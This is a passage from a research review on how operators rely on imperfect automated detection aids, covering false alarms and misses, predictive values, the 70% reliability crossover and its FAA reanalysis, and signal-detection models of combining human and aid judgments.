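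The predictive values make the result less surprising. Changing the threshold of the simple on-off alert lowered its PPV only from 78% to 72% and raised its NPV from 71% to 82%. Pilots therefore had only slightly more reason to doubt an alert, and could be somewhat more confident that no alert meant no target. The PPVs of the two poor gauge aids differed far more, at 56% and 100%.

The term "false-alarm-prone" covers aids that should affect operators very differently. A few more false alarms may be worth accepting to reduce misses, as long as most alerts remain true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems that look for rare events, where the PPV may be well below 50%.

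### Why might false alarms weaken reliance?

Researchers still have to explain why false alarms sometimes make operators watch the raw data even when the aid is silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. A voice that announces a failure when the gauge is normal is obviously wrong, while a miss may pass unnoticed. Annoyed operators may then decide that the aid is bad in general, whether it alerts or stays silent. But this difference in noticeability should have mattered less than usual in the gauge experiment, because students learned from the flash after each trial about any failure they had overlooked.

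If false alarms change behaviour by lowering people's general trust in an aid, trust ratings should reflect this. In the tank picture experiment they barely did. Chen and Terrence also found no difference in rated trust between students with high and low attentional control, although the two groups used the aids in opposite ways. Either questionnaires are a poor measure of the trust that guides behaviour, or something other than a general loss of trust is responsible.

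Interruption is another possible explanation, since the false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment gave nine times as many spoken alerts as the miss-prone one. Wickens and Colcombe found weak evidence for this. With their false-alarm-prone alert, pilots tracked slightly worse when the alert was a voice than when it was a coloured border, but there was no such difference with the more balanced alert. However, Dixon and colleagues measured tracking before the spoken alert, so interruptions could explain their result only if the disturbance lasted into the next trial.

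In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) favour the idea that people are especially afraid of missing something. They showed 72 students a blurred grid of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An aid displayed either "target" or "no target", so its "no target" messages were as visible as its alerts. Students won ten points for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and could give up two points for another look.

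When both messages were right 80% of the time, students took another look more often after "no target" than after "target". With a lower-PPV aid, they often re-checked both messages when the task was presented as cancer screening, but much less when it was presented as sorting two harmless kinds of tissue, even though the points were the same. Wiczorek and Meyer take the extra looks after "no target" as evidence, though not conclusive, that reliance is more fragile than compliance because people want to avoid missing a critical event.

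Some of the re-checking may have a simpler cause. A student can confirm that a 3 is present by seeing one digit clearly, but has to rule out all nine to confirm that it is absent. One second may often have been enough for the first task but not the second. This would fit with students re-checking "no target" more often under the harmless description as well. It doesn't explain why the cancer description made the difference larger, so fear of missing something probably plays some part. If it does, soldiers expecting an ambush may rely less on the absence of a cue than students do.

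### What changes when targets are rare

In nearly all of these experiments, about half of the cases contained a target or failure. The next table compares some of the aids with the tile aid from the first section, where about 1% of tiles contained a target.

| Aid | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge experiment, false-alarm-prone | 56% | 100% |
| Gauge experiment, miss-prone | 100% | 56% |
| Cockpit alert, balanced | 78% | 71% |
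| Cockpit alert, false-alarm-prone | 72% | 82% |
| Tile aid, very low threshold | 3% | 99.99% |
| Tile aid, very high threshold | 81% | 99.4% |

With the very high threshold, the tile aid misses more than half of the targets, yet more than 99% of the tiles it leaves unmarked contain no target. An operator would have almost no reason to search the unmarked tiles and would probably not find the missed targets. Students with the miss-prone gauge aid caught most of its misses because the aid was wrong 44% of the time when it gave no alert, so they had good reason to keep watching. The laboratory comparison therefore probably understates how harmful misses would be in a real search.

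It may also understate the harm from false alarms, because a PPV of 3% is far worse than anything these students encountered. The experiments on cry-wolf effects suggest that busy operators would ignore many of such an aid's alerts.

A designer can calculate how many true alerts operators can ignore before a lower threshold loses its benefit. The tile aid marks 9.0 out of 10 targets at the lower, example threshold and 7.3 at the high one. If operators act on every true alert at the high threshold, the lower one finds more targets only if they act on more than 7.3 ÷ 9.0, or 81%, of its true alerts. The students in the gauge experiment exceeded this, at 93%, but the busy drone pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid fell short, detecting 42% of failures.

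Wrong identifications matter as well. The example threshold produces 50 false alarms and the higher one produces 10. If operators accepted 35% of them, as the gauge students did, they would wrongly report about 18 objects at the example threshold and 3 or 4 at the higher one. With the example threshold, they would therefore find at most 1.7 more targets but make about 14 more wrong reports. That threshold may be a good choice if somebody checks each report before anyone acts on it, but a terrible one if each report leads to a strike.

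## How reliable must an aid be before it helps?

The usual answer is that an aid must be right about 70% of the time. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments and estimated that people generally do better with an aid than without one above this level, and worse below it. A later reanalysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put the crossover point at 65%, with a margin of error from 39% to 72%.

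In all six studies in the reanalysis that tested two imperfect aids, the more reliable aid helped more or did less harm. But there is probably no single level of reliability above which aids help and below which they do harm. All of the reanalysis's evidence that poor aids do harm comes from two studies by one research group, in which participants had other tasks besides searching. Aids of nearly the same reliability greatly helped people who only had to search.

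### How Wickens and Dixon got 70%

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, the FAA reanalysis, describe the earlier review's method in detail. Wickens and Dixon accepted an experiment only if it met four conditions:

1. Participants could see all of the raw data that the aid used.
2. The experiment included work without the aid, and work with an aid that made errors. Results from perfect aids did not count.
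3. The published account gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.
4. Participants had met the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it could be wrong.

These conditions make the comparison fair, but they also limit where the 70% figure applies. A drone that searches behind a hill doesn't meet the first condition because the soldier has no other view of that ground. Such an aid might be worth having at a much lower reliability, since nobody would search there without it. An operator who believes the aid is never wrong doesn't meet the fourth condition and could need an aid that is more than 70% reliable.

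It isn't clear how many experiments met the conditions. The review's abstract gives 20, Rein and colleagues say 16, and the studies they list as kept or dropped add up to 17. The studies yielded 35 comparisons of working with and without an aid, because many of them tested several aids or measured several things.

Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if participants did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. For example, if participants did worse with an 80% reliable aid than with none, and worse still with a 60% reliable one, the first aid scored −1 and the second −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line rose with reliability and crossed zero at 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

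At 70% reliability, significant gains and significant losses balance out on average, but an aid that reliable could still make a difference to a particular operator in a particular job.

The scores also don't reflect the size of an effect. They are based on statistical significance, which depends heavily on how many people took part. In the FAA's data, students watching a simulated air traffic display improved by 0.43 standard deviations with an aid, which was significant and would score 1. A larger improvement of 1.06 standard deviations, on one measure for student pilots judging whether aircraft would conflict, was not significant and would score 0.

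### The FAA's reanalysis

The FAA had reason to revisit the figure because it was considering showing the output of its Conflict Probe software on the radar controller's screen. The software predicts up to 20 minutes ahead which aircraft will come too close to each other, but controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts. Rein and colleagues wanted to know how accurate it had to be.

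They used the same four conditions, kept nine of the earlier studies and added three others. They dropped eight, mostly because these did not compare a specific aid with suitable unaided work. The eight included Yeh and Wickens's 2001 experiment on cueing in a simulated flight and Maltz and Shinar's 2003 study of cued target acquisition, which were closer to target cueing than most of the studies they kept.

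The new set had 34 comparisons from 12 studies. For each one, Rein and colleagues calculated an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (average performance with the aid − average performance without it) ÷ standard deviation.

A positive d means that people did better with the aid. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. The line that best fitted the 34 comparisons was

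d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64.

| Reliability | Calculation | Predicted effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.27 − 4.64 | −0.37 |
| 0.70 | 4.98 − 4.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 5.69 − 4.64 | 1.05 |

Going by the equation alone, an aid neither helps nor harms when it is right about 65% of the time (4.64 ÷ 7.11 = 0.65). An aid that is right 60% of the time would do modest harm, and one that is right 80% of the time would help a lot.

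Reliability accounts for only 24% of the variation in the effects. Individual comparisons typically differ from the predicted effect by about 1.6 standard deviations, which is far more than the predicted effect itself at 60% or 70% reliability. Even at 80%, an aid that made people worse at detecting targets would not be surprising.

To see how uncertain the crossover was, Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples from their 34 comparisons and fitted a line to each. The middle 95% of the crossovers ran from 0.39 to 0.72. The bottom of that range means little, because the least reliable aid in any of the studies was right 60% of the time.

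The true uncertainty is probably greater still, because the sampling treated the 34 comparisons as independent. Several often came from one study, sometimes as different measures of the same aid. If whole studies were drawn at random instead, 12 at a time, about one draw in nine would include neither of the two studies in which an aid did harm, and the data from that draw would contain no crossover.

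Two comparisons from *Making Unreliable Automation Useful* (St. John and Manes, 2002) had an unusually strong influence on the line. In both, students searched an artificial display with an aid that was right 95% of the time. The effects were 5.78 and 6.46, several times larger than what researchers normally call large. Without these two comparisons, the crossover moves only slightly, to 0.62, but the line becomes about half as steep. The predicted harm at 60% reliability shrinks from −0.37 to about −0.1, and the predicted benefit at 80% falls from 1.05 to about 0.65.

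### Three points of reliability, three standard deviations of benefit

The most extreme contrast in the FAA's data is between aids that were almost equally reliable. In Dixon and Wickens's drone simulations, participants did several tasks at once. With aids that were 64% reliable, they did worse than with no aid on every measure in the table, by 0.42 to 0.78 standard deviations. In *Effects of Automated Cueing on Decision Implementation in a Visual Search Task* (Galster, Bolia and colleagues, 2001), participants only had to search an artificial display, and they did better by about three standard deviations with an aid that was 67% reliable.

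A difference of three percentage points in reliability can't explain that. The tasks differed in many ways, but an obvious possible explanation is whether participants had anything else to do, and the rest of the data also suggest this.

| | Comparisons | Average reliability | Better with the aid | No difference | Worse with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aided task only | 19 | 84% | 19 | 0 | 0 |
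| Other tasks as well | 15 | 68% | 4 | 2 | 9 |

(The table counts the direction of each effect, whether or not it was statistically significant.)

People who had only one task did better with the aid in every comparison. But the single-task experiments also used much more reliable aids on average. The fitted line therefore partly reflects a difference between busy people with unreliable aids and undistracted people with reliable ones, and some of the apparent effect of reliability may be due to workload. Within the 19 single-task comparisons, the correlation between reliability and benefit is only about 0.08.

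That near-zero correlation doesn't show that reliability is unimportant when people have a single task, because those 19 comparisons still mix very different jobs. Comparing aids within the same study is a better test, because the task and the type of participant stay the same. Six studies allow this. Where a study reported several effects for one aid, the table gives their average.

| Task | Less reliable aid | Effect (d) | More reliable aid | Effect (d) |
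|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a simulated drone | 64% | −0.58 | 80% | −0.18 |
| Air traffic control | 67% | 0.07 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Driving with collision warnings | 71% | 1.07 | 96% | 1.69 |
| Searching an artificial display | 75% | 1.43 | 95% | 6.12 |
| Combat identification | 75% | 0.75 | 88% | 1.59 |
| Watching a simulated air traffic display | 95% | 0.47 | 98% | 0.81 |

In all six comparisons, operators did better with the more reliable aid, but in none did higher reliability turn harm into benefit. The drone operators did worse on average with both of their imperfect aids than with no aid, although the harm at 80% was small and not statistically significant. The other five groups did better with both of their aids than with none. The change from harm to benefit appears only when one compares results across different studies.

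Extending a straight line through each pair of results would put the crossover at about 87% for the drone operators, 66% for the air traffic controllers and 63% for combat identification. Estimates based on only two points are very uncertain, so none of these figures should replace the 70%. They do suggest that somebody choosing an aid for a busy drone operator should want reliability considerably above 70%.

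Rein and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for harm is weak. All nine negative effects in their data come from the drone simulations and the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, which used similar tasks and came from the same research group. Without those two studies, they say, they could not estimate a crossover. A line fitted to the other 24 comparisons reaches zero effect at a reliability of about 30%, far below any reliability tested in those comparisons.

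The original review had slightly broader evidence, with five studies showing significant drops in performance. The reanalysis excluded three of these because they did not directly compare aided with unaided work, a comparison needed to identify a crossover.

### A combat aid that was 75% reliable, or 67%

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) is the study in the FAA's table that comes closest to a soldier's work. Students decided whether a target was a friend or an enemy, with or without a simulated identification aid. The aid labelled each target either "friend", which was always correct, or "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a neutral or a friend that the aid had failed to identify.

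Rein and colleagues list the two versions of this aid as 75% and 88% reliable. Schuler's summary of the same experiment lists them as 67% and 80% reliable. Schuler's figures are lower because they are positive predictive values (PPVs), which exclude correct "friend" answers. The weaker aid is therefore above the 70% crossover by Rein's figure but below it by Schuler's.

The students did better with both versions of the aid, by 0.75 standard deviations with the weaker one, which was not statistically significant, and by a statistically significant 1.59 with the better one.

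Even the weaker aid seemed useful, perhaps partly because it never labeled an enemy as a friend. Students could accept every "friend" label and save their effort for the unknowns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment was also never wrong when it gave no alarm, yet it did more harm than any other aid in the FAA's data. The gauge students, however, had a second task and could read the gauge well without help.

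Operators must also recognise an aid's pattern of errors to benefit from that pattern. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the final report of a Canadian defence project, summarises three experiments on the reliability of such aids. People's trust in an aid guided how they used it, but that trust did not necessarily match the aid's reliability.

### An aid that is switched off can be 70% reliable

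An aid that never gives an alert can still be highly reliable, as the tile example showed. If 30% of cases contain a target, such an aid is 70% reliable, which is the usual threshold for an aid to be worth having.

The same problem affects some of the aids in the FAA's data. In *Automation Cueing Modulates Cerebral Blood Flow and Vigilance* (Hitchcock, Warm and colleagues, 2003), the poorer aid was 95% reliable but detected only 40% of the critical events. Its hit rate and PPV imply that only about one event in twenty was critical, so an aid that never gave a cue would also have been about 95% reliable. One of the drone simulation's aids detected 89% of failures but counts as only 80% reliable, so the fitted line treats it as much worse than the first aid.

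The FAA found that the reliability of its Conflict Probe software could be almost any number. Engineers had tested the software on about 17,000 pairs of aircraft, using recorded traffic around Washington that they had shifted in time to create conflicts. A conflict meant that two aircraft were less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the test included every pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet, and many of those would not have worried a controller at all.

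| Best result in the Washington test | Value |
|---|---|
| Reliability, counting all correct rejections | 96% |
| Reliability, counting no correct rejections | 19% |
| Hit rate (best experimental version) | 91% |
| PPV | 20% |

The software is well above the crossover and its margin of error at 96%, and well below both at 19%, even though the software and the controller's screen are the same in both rows. Rein and colleagues think the right figure lies somewhere in between, and that controllers should help decide which pairs are worth counting.

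They also note that the studies behind the meta-analysis were no more consistent. Some reported no correct rejections, while in others these made up as much as 95% of events. The 65% figure therefore averages different kinds of measurement, and an engineer comparing a new aid with it cannot know which kind to use. Target cueing is especially vulnerable to this problem because, as the tile example showed, an analyst can raise an aid's reliability just by cutting the pictures into smaller pieces.

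### What 75% means as a d′ of 1.35

Sensitivity, or d′, avoids part of the problem because it does not depend on how common targets are or where the designer sets the threshold. Wickens and Colcombe give the crossover from the 2007 review in this form, as a reliability of around 0.75 or a d′ of 1.35. (They don't explain why they use 0.75 and not 0.70, but it is within the review's margin of error.)

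The conversion assumes that the aid is equally good with targets and non-targets. An aid that is right on 75% of each has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%, so

d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.25) = 0.674 − (−0.674) = 1.35.

On the same assumption, a reliability of 0.70 corresponds to a d′ of 1.05, and a reliability of 0.65 corresponds to a d′ of 0.77. The aid in Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment fits the assumption fairly well. It had a reliability of 75%, a hit rate of 78%, a false alarm rate of 29%, and a d′ of 1.33.

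When targets are rare, the two measures soon diverge, as they did for the tile aid. If 1% of cases contain a target, a detector with a d′ of 1.35 is 75% reliable when its threshold is in the middle. If the threshold is strict enough that only 1% of empty cases cause a false alarm, the same detector is 98% reliable but finds only about one target in six.

A crossover in d′ would therefore be easier to apply across settings than a crossover in reliability. It would still not be enough to determine whether an aid helps, because two aids with the same d′ can give very different numbers of false alarms. It also cannot be calculated properly from the FAA's data, which lack the false alarm rate for 12 of the 34 comparisons, usually because the original researchers never defined a correct rejection.

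### No cutoff for hit rate, false alarm rate or PPV

Rein and colleagues also tried the other standard measures, but none gave a usable threshold. Neither hit rate nor positive predictive value (PPV) was reliably related to how much an aid helped, and the correlation was 0.18 for both.

False alarm rate looked more promising as a predictor of an aid's benefit, but the evidence for it was weak. Aids with more false alarms seemed to help less, and the fitted line reached zero benefit at a false alarm rate of 51%. The relationship narrowly missed statistical significance, however, and depended on four comparisons: two very large benefits in St. John and Manes's search task, and two large losses in the gauge experiment, where the aid gave false alarms on 80% of the trials with no failure. Without those four, the trend reversed, and aids with more false alarms appeared to help more. That is implausible,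 and mainly shows that we can learn little from the remaining data.

No cutoff based on hit rate and PPV could separate all the helpful aids in the table from the harmful ones, because two aids with opposite effects had the same values. Both detected every signal, and 56% of each aid's alerts were true. Students in the gauge experiment did more than two standard deviations worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than without it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conservative Versus Optimal Collision Avoidance Warning System Thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000), experienced drivers did about one standard deviation better with a collision warning aid than without it. The gauge aid had a higher false alarm rate (80% versus 47%), but the tasks and the people also differed.

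PPV still matters because it strongly affects whether people follow an alert, as the experiments on frequent false alarms showed. Whether following more alerts improves performance depends on what the operator would have done otherwise, which varied widely across these 12 studies. Rein and colleagues consider PPV the most promising measure for controllers, who can easily understand how many false alerts come with each true one. The best changes to the Conflict Probe reduced that number from about nine to four.

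### How good is the operator alone?

An aid competes with the operator's own eyes. Suppose an operator is right in a share U of cases when working alone, the aid is right in a share R, and the operator adopts the aid's answer in a share s of cases, chosen at random. The operator will then be right in a share

U + s × (R − U)

of cases. This is higher than U only if R is higher than U. For such an operator, the crossover is simply his or her own unaided accuracy, whether that is 55% or 95%. Real operators are usually more selective about when to follow an aid, and in principle one who knew exactly when to ignore it would never lose by having it. But the formula shows why a single figure for everybody is implausible.

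The toy-block experiments at Colorado State University fit this well. An arrow that was right 83% of the time clearly helped students who were right only about 65% of the time alone. In an easier search, a real detector that was right 89% of the time hardly improved the accuracy of people who were already right about 90% of the time. The less reliable aid improved accuracy much more, although both aids were well above 70% reliable.

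At the opposite extreme, students in the gauge experiment had a d′ of 3.03 without an aid, or roughly 93% of trials correct if their errors were balanced. The two imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials. The largest losses in the FAA's data therefore come from people who hardly needed help with detection and were given very unreliable aids.

Rein and colleagues have the same worry about air traffic control. Most participants in the 12 studies were not experts in the task, and novices have more room to improve. Experienced controllers already perform well, so even an aid that was right 80% or 90% of the time might make them worse. The only evidence on this in their table is mildly reassuring. In *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2010), certified controllers did moderately better with a 75% reliable aid than without help, and about the same with a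 67% reliable one. One study can't settle the question, particularly since the aids also made different kinds of errors, with only misses from the weaker aid and only false alarms from the better one.

An operator's unaided skill at detecting targets also changes from hour to hour. A soldier who can easily see vehicles on open ground at noon may see almost nothing in a tree line at dusk. An aid that is a nuisance at noon could therefore help at dusk, unless its own accuracy fell just as sharply.

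### How researchers have used the figure since

Researchers still treat 70% reliability as a benchmark. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students steered a drifting circle with a joystick while checking photographs for people, with an aid that was right on 80 of 100 trials. By the last quarter of the experiment, many were accepting nearly all of the aid's answers without checking. Schuler and Yang consider this logical because the aid's reliability was above 70%.

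The inference is weaker than it looks. Only 32 of the 100 trials contained a threat, so an aid that always answered "safe" would have been 68% reliable. The experiment also can't show whether the aid helped, because nobody worked without it. The students' scores for detecting threats stayed about the same throughout, while their average joystick score per quarter rose from 156 to 202. The aid may have freed their attention for the joystick, or they may have improved with practice.

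The students also disagreed about how useful the aid was. Its alerts were correct 70% of the time. By the end, 16 students followed nearly all of the alerts without checking them, while 15 followed almost none without checking.

Schuler's more recent meta-analysis also found a threshold of about 70%, but this is the PPV at which operators seem to switch from checking alerts to following them blindly. Schuler notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's threshold and suggests that operators check alerts when doing so is worthwhile. But Wickens and Dixon's threshold is a reliability, which can differ widely from PPV. In St. John and Manes's search task, the aid that was 95% reliable had a PPV of only 66%. Schuler also examined how people use aids, not how well they perform with them, so the analysis neither confirms nor revises Wickens and Dixon's threshold.

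The FAA did not rely on the meta-analysis to set a standard for the Conflict Probe. Rein and colleagues had called for realistic air traffic control simulations that varied the software's accuracy. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) followed up in *Separation management human-in-the-loop simulation*, which assessed how the factors behind the alerts' reliability affected controllers' performance, attitudes and behaviour. An army choosing a target cueing aid could run a similar simulation with its own operators and imagery. The simulation would need realistically rare targets, the operators' usual other duties, and a group working without the aid.

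## Why does a poor aid hurt operators who could ignore it?

The drone pilots and the students watching a gauge did worse with some aids than with none. An operator who knew exactly how far to trust an aid would never do worse with it, because they could ignore it if it were useless.

A poor aid hurts operators partly because even a perfect user gains very little from it, so small mistakes in using it can turn the gain into a loss. People also adjust too little to an aid's quality, so they tend to follow poor aids too often and good ones too seldom. Evaluating a cue also takes time, even if the operator rejects it.

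### How much can an ideal operator gain?

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, split the effect of an aid into two parts. The first is the value of the information the aid adds to what the person already has, which is never negative if the person uses the aid ideally. The second is a penalty for combining the two sources of information badly. The aid does harm when the penalty is larger than the value.

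Signal detection theory shows how large the value can be. Suppose that the operator and the aid each judge how much an object resembles a target, that their errors are unrelated, and that the aid displays its actual score. An ideal operator adds the two judgments together, weighting each by the sensitivity (d′) of its source. The sensitivity of the pair is then

d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)²).

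An operator with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 1 together reach a d′ of √5, or 2.24. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 3 together reach √11.25, or 3.35. If half of the objects are targets, the first pair is right in 87% of cases, compared with 84% for the operator alone. The second pair is right in 95%, compared with 93% for the aid alone.

Most aids give only a yes-or-no cue, which is less informative. An object that barely passes the threshold gets the same box as one that passes it easily, so the operator has to give both boxes the same weight. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that the best possible result with such an aid is roughly

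√(d′(human)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(human) × d′(aid)).

This gives 2.10 for the first pair and 3.15 for the second. For the first pair, then, perfect use of the aid would correct only one or two more cases in a hundred.

Using the wrong weights can easily reduce d′ by more than that. If the first operator could see the aid's scores but gave them the same weight as their own judgment, the pair would have a d′ of (2 + 1) ÷ √2, or 2.12, which is slightly better than the operator working alone. With an aid whose d′ was only 0.5, equal weighting would give 1.77, well below the operator's own 2.

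The formulas also assume that the operator and the aid make unrelated errors, which is doubtful when both use the same image. Suppose a vehicle's long outline makes an operator favour "launcher" by 3 to 1, and the software marked the vehicle because of the same outline. The mark then adds no new evidence, but an operator who treats it as separate evidence of the same strength will reach odds of 9 to 1. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. In their model, a weak aid can make such a person perform worse when its information partly overlaps with what the person already has. When the overlap is high, no aid helps, however good it is. They derived this result mathematically and did not test it on operators.

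### How far should a cue move the operator's threshold?

An operator can use a yes-or-no aid well by requiring less visual evidence to report a target when the aid alerts and more when it does not. The earlier rule for setting an aid's threshold also gives the amount of evidence to require, if the base rate is replaced by the probability of a target given whether the aid alerted.

For the tile aid, with equal costs for both errors, an operator working alone should report a target only if the visual evidence favours one by more than 100 to 1. After an alert, 9 out of 59 tiles contain a target, so odds of 5.6 to 1 are enough. When the aid is silent, the operator should require 950 to 1. Meyer and Kuchar note that the ratio between the thresholds for silence and for an alert depends only on the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate, not on the operator's skill or the costs of errors. *Calculating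 Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a 2025 experiment, converts such odds into a position on the scale of visual evidence by dividing their natural logarithm by the operator's d′. An operator with a higher d′ should therefore move the threshold less.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how far people actually move it. In three experiments at Flinders University in Australia, 113 adults judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. The dominant colour made up about 52% of each image. A cover story described the images as mineral samples and the aid as a chemical test, so participants had reason to think the aid used different evidence from theirs. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, as the instructions said. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid,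 and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The ideal shift was 1.19 in either direction. Participants shifted by 0.54 when the aid indicated orange and by 0.60 when it indicated blue, about half the ideal. Shifts this small would be roughly right for an aid that is correct 78% of the time.

Bartlett and McCarley also compared participants' results with seven strategies for combining two judgments. The table adds the average differences they found to participants' actual gain.

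| Strategy | Gain in d′ over working alone |
|---|---|
| Weight both scores by sensitivity | 1.54 |
| Weight both scores equally | 1.46 |
| Shift the threshold ideally after a yes-or-no cue | 1.23 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | 1.00 |
| Always follow whichever of the two is better | 0.83 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | 0.65 |
| **What participants achieved** | **0.54** |
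| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 0.27 |

The aid clearly helped, but participants gained less than half of what was possible with a yes-or-no cue. Most of them would have done better by copying the aid's answer every time. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, but participants seem to have ignored it. Awarding points for right answers made no clear difference either.

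Participants performed about as well as if they had followed the aid in 93% of disagreements, but they can't have been using this strategy, because it would have moved their thresholds much further. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could still use the strategy to predict roughly how well people will do with an aid. Those predictions may be too optimistic for more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched X-ray images for knives with an aid that was also 93% reliable, and their performance was closest to what they would have achieved by settling disagreements with a coin toss.

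People seem to work better with each other than with an aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a summary of experiments with an aid whose d′ was 3, reports that participants combined their judgments with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes pairs who looked for a faint difference in contrast, talked it over when they disagreed, and did better together than the better partner did alone. Talking lets each partner find out how sure the other is, which a yes-or-no cue doesn't show. The partners in such pairs probably also differ less in ability than the participants and their aid did. Other research found that two people of very different ability did worse together than the better one did alone.

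None of these aids showed where to look, so the benchmarks may underestimate the benefit of a target cue. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1977 experiment by Murrell in which participants looked for a longer line among 16 lines in four groups. A cue helped them only if it showed which group to examine.

### A poor aid is usually wrong when it disagrees

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave people an aid that was plainly worse than they were. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University decided whether products were faulty from the lengths of vertical bars, first alone and then with an aid. Half of the products were faulty. One aid was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. All the students got feedback after each decision in training, but only half continued to get it afterwards.

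| | Poor aid | Good aid |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of the aid | 1.05 | 2.6 |
| d′ of students alone | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Best possible d′ together | about 2.0 | about 2.8 |
| Actual d′ together, without feedback | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Actual d′ together, with feedback | 1.61 | 2.48 |

(The best possible values are calculated from the ideal threshold shifts.)

The students did significantly worse with the poor aid than they had done alone, and feedback didn't help. With the good aid, they did significantly better only if they had feedback, and even then they did slightly worse than the aid would have done by itself.

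*Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out a simple way to understand such results. An aid can correct a person who would have been wrong, or mislead one who would have been right. It makes the person worse when the second happens more often than the first:

U × (1 − R) × m > (1 − U) × R × k.

Here U is the person's accuracy without the aid, and R is the aid's accuracy. The variable m is the share of the aid's mistakes that the person follows when they would have been right on their own, and k is the share of its corrections that the person accepts when they would have been wrong on their own.

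Working alone, the students were right about 81% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the poor aid's, it could have corrected them in about 13% of cases and misled them in about 24%. So the aid was right in only about a third of the cases where it disagreed with the students, even though it was right 70% of the time overall, and it could change an answer only when they disagreed. To benefit, the students had to accept its corrections nearly twice as readily as its mistakes. The good aid was right in about two thirds of disagreements, so even following it in a random share of them would have helped.

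The students could have managed this by following the poor aid only when the bars left them unsure, which is what an ideal threshold shift does. The ideal shift was about 0.47 in either direction. With feedback, the students shifted their threshold by an average of 0.6 after a red cue and 0.5 after a green one. Without feedback, they shifted it by 0.5 and 0.2. If they had made those shifts consistently, their d′ would have risen to nearly 2.0.

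But a student who copied the aid on a random quarter of trials, and ignored it on the rest, would show an apparent shift of about 0.4 and a d′ of about 1.6, which is close to what happened. The students may therefore have given the aid a reasonable weight on average, but followed it in the wrong cases. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, found support for something similar in a different task. A mixture of two strategies best fitted their data, with people shifting their threshold too little on some trials and deferring to the aid on others.

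Tiredness may also explain some of the loss. The students always worked alone first and did the 200 trials with the aid at the end of the session. No group continued alone for comparison.

Wiczorek and Meyer had expected students to rely on an aid when they trusted it more than themselves. On five-point scales, the students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5 on average, their trust in the good aid at 3.4 and their trust in the poor one at 2.5. Yet they sometimes followed the poor aid. Self-confidence did not predict how students used the aids. Trust predicted how much they relied on a green cue, but the correlation was only 0.31. That correlation combined both groups, so it may partly reflect that students with the better aid trusted it more and relied on it more.

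Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat an aid as a teammate, and feel they should use some of its advice and contribute something themselves. They cite research in which even experts accepted about 20% of the advice that novices gave them. Their explanation would account for both results, but the experiment did not test it.

### Do people overuse aids or underuse them?

Researchers call it misuse when people rely on an aid they would do better without, and disuse when they don't rely on one that would help. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), an Army Research Laboratory report, describes experiments that seem to show both. Students saw each photograph of terrain at Fort Sill for three quarters of a second and judged whether it showed a camouflaged soldier.

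In one experiment, the students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. Their error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as more misuse than disuse. The difference doesn't show this, because anyone who uses an aid sensibly will make more errors when it is wrong.

The evidence for disuse is stronger. In other experiments, students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine how many cafeteria coupons they earned. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers.

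In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants fell furthest short of ideal performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when the aid could have helped them most. Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments found that people generally gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. Both errors could come from adjusting too little to the quality of the aid, since someone who treats every aid as moderately good will underuse the best ones and overuse the worst.

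Underuse is easy to overlook because it seldom makes people perform worse than they would without the aid. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study fell further short of the ideal with the good aid than with the poor one, but only the poor aid made them score lower than they did with no aid.

People may underuse an aid mainly when they already have an opinion. That would help explain why the students followed nearly four in five wrong arrows to the wrong toy blocks. They had to search a whole room to get evidence of their own, whereas participants in the dot experiments saw everything at a glance.

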